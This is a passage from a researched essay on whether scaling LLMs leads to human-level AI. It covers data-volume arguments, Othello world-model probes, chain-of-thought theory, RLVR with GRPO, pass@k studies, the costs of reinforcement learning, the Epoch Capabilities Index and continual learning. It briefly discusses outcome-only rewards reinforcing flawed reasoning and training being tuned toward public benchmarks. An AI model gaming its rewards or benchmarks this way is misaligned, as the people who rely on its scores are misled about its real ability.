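LeCun also argued that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text holds too little data. In the November 2026 interview that IT之家 covered, he compared the 20 to 30 trillion tokens of public text with what a child sees. He estimated the text at about 100 terabytes, at three bytes per token. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, has also taken in about 100 terabytes.

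His sums are roughly right, but in 2024 he gave a different version.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 TB |
| Vision | 16,000 hours × 20 MB/s = 1,152 TB | 16,000 hours × 2 MB/s = 115 TB |
| Vision divided by text | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* had reported that a search for a source for the 20 megabytes turned up an estimate closer to 2. That lower figure, combined with a larger estimate of the text, shrinks a gap of more than fifty to one almost to nothing. But in July 2026 LeCun was still arguing that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all online text, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

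Bytes are a poor measure of useful knowledge. From about as many bytes as a four-year-old has taken in, an LLM learns vastly more law and chemistry, and probably less about how to carry a full cup. Part of the problem is that bytes count repetition. A camera pointed at a blank wall for 16,000 hours would also record 115 terabytes, and although a child's surroundings are more varied, one second of them looks much like the next. Text is repetitive too. Removing everything Chinchilla could predict, at its loss of 1.921 nats per token, would shrink 25 trillion tokens to about 9 terabytes, but nobody has an equally good figure for vision.

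The number of bytes also doesn't measure how relevant the data is. "F = ma" takes up six bytes, but people watched things fall for thousands of years before anyone worked it out. Much writing summarizes what people learned by looking, so a reader can learn the conclusion without making the observations. People who are blind from birth develop ordinary human intelligence without any of the 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun can answer that they still have touch, and in the 2024 interview he put its bandwidth close to that of vision, but then the comparison no longer depends on sight.

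LeCun makes a better argument in the same interview, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic. Writers leave out what every reader already knows from experience. Few people explain that a tablecloth comes along if you pull it by the corner, so a system that learns only from text may have gaps in the most basic human knowledge. How serious these gaps are depends on the task. LLMs have done best at programming and mathematics, where such knowledge matters least. According to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun grants that they are "becoming really good at generating code" but denies that this leads to human-level intelligence.

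The argument also applies less broadly than it used to, because current leading models train on images as well as text and learn from the results of their own actions in software. LeCun said in 2024 that grounding "doesn't need to be physical reality" and could come from a simulation. But he doubts that models can learn much by generating video in full detail, which is why AMI Labs is working on JEPA, a design that predicts abstract features of a scene instead of its pixels.

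### Does a text predictor model the world?

Researchers can test whether prediction alone can produce an internal model of anything if they use a small enough world. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single move can alter many squares, so working out which moves are legal requires knowing the state of the board.

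The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was a legal move about 99.99% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, since the model did almost as well when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

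They then trained a small separate network for each square, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activity whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong less than 2% of the time. Because the information might be present without the model using it, the researchers also changed the activity until the probes read a different board, for example one with a disc flipped from black to white. The model's predictions switched to the moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board couldn't occur in a legal game. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the representation was simpler than Li's group had thought. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a probe can read this from the activity with a plain weighted sum.

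These results refute the claim that a system trained on next-token prediction can only learn which tokens tend to go together, but they don't show that it always learns more. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models gave valid routes almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by their answers, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would be physically impossible. When the researchers forced occasional detours, the success rate of some models fell to about two-thirds. Models trained on random routes handled detours much better than those trained on efficient ones. Similarly, models trained on random Othello games learned a more coherent representation of the game than those trained on championship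 games. Expert data covers only sensible situations, so a model can predict it well even if its knowledge of the streets or the game is incomplete.

All of these are small networks that learned one task. The tests are hard to repeat on a frontier model because they involve comparing the network with an exact description of the true world, and nobody has one for everything the internet covers. Researchers have found particular mechanisms in production models, such as the one described earlier for predicting line breaks. So current LLMs contain some real models of what they write about, but nobody yet knows how complete these are.

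### How much can a model compute before it answers?

Every token passes through the same number of layers, so a model does no more computation to produce the answer to a hard sum than to produce the word "the". Because of this fixed depth, a kind of shallow circuit can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, as William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). Their proof assumes that the transformer's numbers have limited precision. In these circuits, which form the class TC⁰, the number of operations that have to happen one after another stays the same however long the input is.

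Given five cups and a list of swaps, the obvious way to find the final arrangement is to update it after every swap. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ circuits can't solve this problem for lists of every length. If they are right, any given transformer that must answer at once will fail on long enough lists, regardless of its training.

Chain of thought removes this limit. When a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so it can record the arrangement after each swap. In a 2023 paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve the cup problem with a number of written steps proportional to the number of swaps. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly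 the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

Sinha and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. When models had to give the total immediately, DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) couldn't reliably handle more than six numbers in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't explain the failure beyond six numbers, though, because a shallow circuit can add up a long list, so real models fall well short of what their depth would allow.

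Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found a similar shortfall on problems that combine many simple steps. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and almost none of the longer ones. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications, it was nearly perfect on the sizes included in that training but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general procedure, and argued that errors would compound as problems grew.

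The scores are out of date. A model that can do 2,176 additions should easily manage the 25 single-digit products in a five-digit by five-digit multiplication, and an agent can get the exact answer by writing one line of code. The explanation is harder to dismiss because it concerns problems outside the range of training, and better scores may only mean that this range has grown.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

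In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published the most widely discussed test of whether written reasoning had solved the problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, that the researchers could make harder step by step. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were still well below their token limit. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

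Critics objected to the experiment's design. Alex Lawsen replied within days in a comment that listed Claude Opus as its first author. He pointed out that the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the output limit. This is true of the largest versions but can't explain the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, the 1,023 moves for ten disks take about 10,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the models' success was already falling off beyond five or six disks.

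LeCun's formula explains the result better. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. A model that gets 0.3% of moves wrong will solve seven disks 68% of the time, ten disks 5% of the time and twelve disks almost never, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result this way, arguing that the models had the correct plan but failed to carry it out, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. The million-move solution supports this interpretation, because a weaker model solved 20 disks once software was catching its mistakes.

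A constant error rate doesn't explain two of Apple's findings. First, the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after a handful of moves in a solvable river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. The model seems to have relied on familiarity, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the river crossing is much rarer in that form.

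Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, would expect that. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases similar to their training data but badly to other cases. He thinks reliable reasoning requires combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in a conventional program. He presented Apple's paper as a possible knockout blow for LLMs and called it embarrassing that the models couldn't reliably solve a puzzle that an AI program had solved in the 1950s.

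Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* has proved a poor forecast, given what LLMs have done since. His preferred design, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs, has done better. LLMs are used this way when they write and run a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, or submit a proof to a checker, and in 2025 Marcus claimed such systems as a vindication. He has a point, but these systems also fit the extension view, since the LLM writes the program and determines how the result is used. Marcus's claim about unfamiliar problems is still unresolved. Testing it requires problems unlike anything in the training data, and nobody outside the companies knows what that data contains.

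## 2024 to 2025: from more text to reinforcement learning

Until 2024, scaling an LLM mostly meant pretraining a larger network on more text. By late 2025, it also meant doing more reinforcement learning after pretraining and letting the model reason longer each time someone used it. Companies changed course partly because they expected text to run short and partly because the new methods improved models more for the same money. The change weakened one argument for the scaling view, because the scaling laws that had made that view persuasive described only pretraining.

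### The supply of text

Under Chinchilla's recipe, training data grows in proportion to the size of the network, but the supply of human-written text doesn't grow with computing power. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with an estimate of all public text written by people. They forecast that if trends continue, training sets will reach roughly the size of that whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers use more text per parameter than Chinchilla did, as they now often do.

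Training doesn't have to stop at that point. A company can keep enlarging the network, but the data penalty in the loss formula then stays the same. Villalobos and colleagues name some ways to keep going, such as training on text that models generate, transferring what a model learns in fields where data is plentiful, and getting more out of the same data. RLVR resembles the first, because the model writes its own training material and an automatic check determines which of it the model learns from. The developer therefore needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs additional text.

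### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 was a large public test of the older approach of scaling up pretraining. The model used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. The notes in *GPT 4.5* list prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices of GPT-4o. The model's reception was cool. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

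GPT-4.5 performed about as well as the scaling trend predicted, although some headlines concluded that scaling was dead. *Pre-training isn't dead* estimated the trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were on or above the trend line. But it compared poorly with o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, on most hard problems. o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

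GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each full generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. At that ratio, if pretraining GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, later training would have cost $2 million. Epoch roughly estimates that reasoning techniques would let a developer match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

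OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from Anthropic's lead in coding. The comparison also covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

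GPT-5 suggests that extra money in 2025 was better spent on reasoning training than on larger pretraining runs, but it doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping. Epoch also expected this advantage to be temporary. It cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months, and every further increase would then be expensive. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

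### One problem, eight attempts

A problem from the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, shows how RLVR works. Everyone in a town of 900 people has a bag of candy hearts. Of these people, 195 also have a diamond ring, 367 have golf clubs and 562 have a garden spade. If 437 people have exactly two of the four items and 234 have exactly three, how many have all four?

Let *x* be the number who own all four and *w* the number who own only the candy. Counting people gives w + 437 + 234 + x = 900. Counting possessions gives w + 2 × 437 + 3 × 234 + 4x = 2,024. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 905 + 3x = 1,124, so *x* is 73.

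The training software has none of this working, only the problem and the number 73. It has the model write several solutions, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ. A short program compares each final answer with 73 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then turns the reward r_i of each attempt into a score called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

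If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token of the right attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Training then moves on to the next problem.

The model can learn to solve a problem without being shown a solution, but at least one of its eight attempts has to succeed. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 85% of its groups.

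The check also ignores how the model got its answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a solution to this problem by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not yet gone through RLVR. The model first derived a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible, and started again. Its second approach ended in the false equation 900 = 1,924. Its third gave 73. The paper presents the solution as correct, but the third approach added the possessions up to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancelled. RLVR would have given this solution the full reward and made its bad arithmetic slightly more likely.

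### Paying for longer answers

The Qwen model reached 73 only because it detected two failures and had room to keep writing. RLVR makes such checking and restarting more common because attempts that include it end in the right answer more often. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) by reinforcement learning alone, and the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

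Longer reasoning helps because writing out steps lets a model get around the fixed depth described earlier. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that accuracy on AIME problems kept rising as the model used more computation on each answer, with roughly equal gains for each doubling. A company could now get a better answer from the same weights by letting the model work longer. The drawback is that the company has to pay for this extra computation on every question, whereas it pays for pretraining only once.

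### Does RLVR create ability or draw it out?

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by reinforcement learning and found strategies that no human player had used. If RLVR does something similar for LLMs, human writing does not limit their abilities. If it only makes a model more consistent at what pretraining already taught it, the limit remains, and the extension view holds only if there is some other way past it.

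To tell the two apart, Yue and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 0.02, a model has a 2% chance of solving the problem in one attempt but about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On an ordinary test, the problem would appear to be beyond the model.

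Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. After RLVR, it solves 80 of them half the time and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 2 to 40. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves about 99 problems and the trained model solves 80.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, though a much milder form of it. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. These are the percentages it solved:

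| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained version's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current RLVR finds no new reasoning and slightly narrows what the model can do. They attributed this to the vast number of possible texts, which means the model finds rewarded answers only close to what it would have written anyway. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by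 a stronger one raised the small model's score at every *k*.

The gain on single attempts is beyond doubt, but the narrowing is less certain. With three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, the trained model did very slightly better than the base model on the new problems at 256 attempts, scoring up to 69.7%. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model lost four that the base model could solve but solved one that the base model never did.

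Lucky guesses also inflate the base models' results in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME questions by hand to check for this. They found valid reasoning from the base model on five of the six questions they could judge, though the candy-hearts solution suggests that they judged leniently. Guessing affects their programming results less, because it almost never produces a program that passes every test.

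A more serious limitation is that the training was short and narrow, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original was weak. On several mathematics benchmarks, where it was already strong, pass@k stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against their conclusion. A curriculum starts with problems that the model sometimes solves and moves to harder ones as it improves. This addresses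 the problem that the model learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) suggested that a model could gain new abilities by combining ones it already has. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, taught a model each function separately, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the result of another. The model got better at chains longer than any it had practised. Ordinary training on correct examples of the same problems didn't have this effect.

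Some arithmetic makes the result less surprising. If a task takes five steps and a model gets each right 20% of the time, it completes the task 0.03% of the time and has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time. Training can therefore enable a model to do a task it almost always failed before, just by making it more reliable at steps it could already do.

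Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A base model presumably gives a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis a nonzero probability, but nobody would call that an ability to prove it. For small models and short training, Yue and colleagues are probably right that RLVR mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. But their experiments can't establish a limit for the far longer training that leading companies now use.

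### What one bit costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that reinforcement learning works but argues that it will soon be too expensive to scale further. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. At Chinchilla's loss, an average token supplies about 2.8 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In RLVR, a model may write 10,000 tokens to learn only whether the final answer was right. That is at most one bit, and only 0.14 bits if the model succeeds 2% of the time. Even at one full bit, RLVR provides about 28,000 times less information per token than pretraining. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that it provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour of training. The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer, and a model trained to manage month-long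 projects may get one bit per month of work.

Bits differ in usefulness. Many of the bits in pretraining concern details such as which name a novelist picked, and one bit about whether a proof works may be as useful as thousands of those. A fixed penalty would also make every gain require more compute without making the gains shrink any faster.

Ord's other argument avoids both problems because it starts from measured performance. *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from letting a model reason 100 times longer takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Others have estimated that a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the usual step between GPT generations, improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in reasoning. Ord combines these estimates and concludes that matching the gain from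 one such step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

On this account, companies could afford the impressive gains of 2024 and 2025 because their spending on reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. A company that spends 1% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can multiply that spending by 100 and only double its total bill. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total bill about 50-fold. Ord expects most further gains to come from ever longer reasoning, which customers pay for with every use.

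Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data behind the 10,000 figure is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Later releases give this reply some support. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to company figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of professional projects while writing 22% fewer tokens, so better results evidently don't always need longer answers. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much reinforcement learning went into the improvement, so Ord could still be right about its cost.

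### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever argued that the problem was more fundamental than cost. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarizes his chronology of AI as an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026. In the interview, he told Patel that pretraining data is finite and that models generalize far worse than people. Models score very well on hard tests but fail at simple things, such as fixing a bug without bringing back the previous one.

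Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks today's models resemble the first student, but to a greater degree. He suspects that companies make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks with public benchmarks in mind. Patel has a related objection to training skills into models in advance.

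The experiment by Yue and colleagues gives a small example of what worries him. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the problems it was practising but by only 3 on new problems of the same kind. The first 150 steps are evidence against this worry, because they also raised the model's score on a different set of mathematics problems from 34.5% to 74.4%. Part of that rise may come from better formatting, since base models often reply in a format that the checking program can't read.

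In a clarification reported by The Decoder (2025), Sutskever said that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling but that "something important" would still be missing. People sometimes cite him as saying that scaling has stopped working, but he didn't claim that. His position is hard to refute because he predicts continued progress. He also has a stake in it, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to do research of this kind. He declined to describe his ideas for making models learn more as people do.

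### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The improvements continued. The best single record of them is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI introduced in October 2025 because leading models were getting nearly perfect scores on many benchmarks. According to the *Epoch impact report 2025*, the index uses more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

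| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Epoch revises the scores as new results come in, and the last figure comes from a later edition than the others. The scores are also less precise than their decimals imply. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

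Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering. This suggests that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for much of the recent progress, but it doesn't prove it, because companies had moved their best efforts to reasoning models, and the record of leading models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5. The timing doesn't match exactly either, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first version of o1 came out.

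The index is good evidence against the prediction that progress would stall once text ran short. In the ten months after Sutskever announced the end of the age of scaling, the top score rose by about 13 points, slightly faster than before. If the trend holds, some model will reach 180 in the autumn of 2027.

The index can't be used to predict what that model will be able to do. The ECI ranks models against one another, and its scale doesn't mark the level of a competent adult or of the best human experts, so it doesn't mark superintelligence either. A single score also hides differences between a model's abilities, which matter for a definition as broad as Bostrom's. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Most of the benchmarks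 also consist of tasks with answers that a program can check. RLVR is best suited to these tasks, so the index may overstate progress on other kinds of work.

Epoch found signs of this when it gave six models tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Another Epoch test, EBR-bench, uses a complex board game to measure whether a model improves at a hard task through repeated attempts. The first results, described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), suggest that AI systems struggle to learn from experience.

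## 2025: continual learning is named as the missing ability

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei and Sutskever, argued in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that LLMs most lack the ability to get better at a job by doing it. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his show, asking models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips for social media and help him write essays passage by passage. He rated the results 5 out of 10, even though these are short tasks that begin and end with text and so ought to suit an LLM.

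Patel was bothered less by the rating than by its failure to rise. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked and thinking about how to work better. With a model, he could only rewrite the prompt. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake, writing down what went wrong, and giving the notes to a new student who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

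Patel granted that models learn within a session. After he rewrote several bad paragraphs himself, the model's next suggestions were often good, but it lost that understanding of his style when the session ended. Summaries of earlier work helped only partly. The programming agent Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

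He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that much of this was a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel hadn't yet put enough work into his tools. If a few paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, he could paste in a collection of such examples at the start of every session. Programmers could record the reason for an improvement in a code comment. Mowshowitz also thought the saxophone comparison left out much of what a user can do, such as sending back the same student in the same state as often as necessary, with a million tokens of notes and new software tools. He added that people also take a long time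 to train. American doctors need college, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and few companies had invested anything comparable in teaching a model one job. He agreed that nobody had solved continual learning, but he expected it sooner than Patel did.

These fixes work best when someone can put the lesson into words or examples. A person also has to notice what went wrong and decide what to save, whereas Patel's editors did this for themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thought that some extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that most useful tasks were limited by something else. At the time, models couldn't match programmers who had three hours for a task, which is too short for most people to learn a profession.

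### A score of zero for memory

Later that year, Hendrycks and colleagues measured the gap with an AGI scale that gives 10 of its 100 points to long-term memory storage. Four points are for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. In typical questions, the model must format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week, describe the main conflict in a film from last weekend, or repeat an address from earlier in the day. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in all three categories. In the two years between the models, the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 out of 10.

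Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition "amnesia" and warn that a high total score can hide how severely it limits a system. They regard long context windows and searches through stored documents as expensive workarounds that become impractical once a task involves weeks of accumulated context.

The score of zero partly reflects this decision about what counts. A chatbot that saves notes and reads them back could answer several of the sample questions. Most of the questions also test recall, but Patel was complaining about skill. A model could remember every address and grocery list from the past year and still be no better at editing transcripts. The questions closest to his complaint test whether a model keeps applying a user's corrections without a reminder.

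### Why train skills in advance?

In December 2025, AI companies were paying for large numbers of simulated workplaces in which models could practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, as people do instead of rehearsing every piece of software they might ever need. If models won't soon learn this way, he wrote, AGI isn't close.

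His best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a standard image-classification problem and it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and tomorrow the biologist will have another small task that nobody else has. People are valuable to employers because they can learn such tasks from a brief explanation, without anyone building a training program for each one.

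Patel partly accepts the reply that it is more efficient to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy of a model relearn it for every customer. He agrees for browsers and other common tools, but not for the large part of most jobs that is specific to one company.

His dilemma leaves out some cases in between. A company that expects its models to learn on the job in three years still has customers who want help with Excel now. A comment under the essay suggests that practice in thousands of simulated workplaces might also teach a model the general ability to find its way around an unfamiliar one. And Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, with a first version in 2026 and human-level learning after another 5 to 10 years. If he is right, it made sense to train skills in advance in 2025. The spending is good evidence that models at the time couldn't easily pick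 up these skills on their own, but weak evidence of how long that will last.

### Can fixed weights imitate learning?

Patel thought continual learning was hard but didn't claim it was impossible. In 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, went further and argued that a network with fixed weights can't do what matters most in continual learning, no matter how long its context window is.

Byrnes's examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a career. In both cases, experience permanently changes the learner's weights, or the brain's equivalent of them. Later learning builds on earlier learning, and the learner discovers things that nobody demonstrated. He thinks people who discuss LLMs often have in mind the much smaller problem of keeping track of information. Better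 notes can help with that, but no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert. Human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for a hundred years would come out with whole new sciences, but he doesn't believe that LLMs with fixed weights would.

Byrnes uses a simpler imitator to test whether training on text written by people, who can learn, gives LLMs the same ability. A program called a deep Q network learns the video game Breakout by starting with random moves and repeatedly adjusting its weights to score better. Researchers train a transformer on a record of this process until it can predict the program's next move, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The original program could go on improving for another 10 million moves and find strategies that appear nowhere in the record, but Byrnes predicts that the transformer won't.

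An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would do better, because it could search every possible program, find the learning algorithm that produced the record, and run it. A transformer can only find the closest match among the computations that fit into its layers. To continue the record properly, it would have to represent another network's weights in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each token, and update them millions of times while its own weights stayed the same.

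Byrnes cites 2022 work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showing that a transformer can imitate a few such updates. One reader of Byrnes's argument added that a transformer's number of layers limits how many successive updates it can imitate in a single pass, however long the context is. A network with 100 layers could imitate about 100 updates, but the program in the example makes a million. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where a million updates lead is to carry them out with software that changes real weights.

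His argument therefore applies only to the kind of model that Omar, in the earlier story of the bet, calls an LLM. Ruth's model, which trains every night on the day's work, would count as a continual learner by Byrnes's standards. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of LLMs could teach itself new concepts in that way, but he treats this as a separate question. He also says that his argument doesn't rule out LLMs reaching superintelligence.

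### A model that has never met linear algebra

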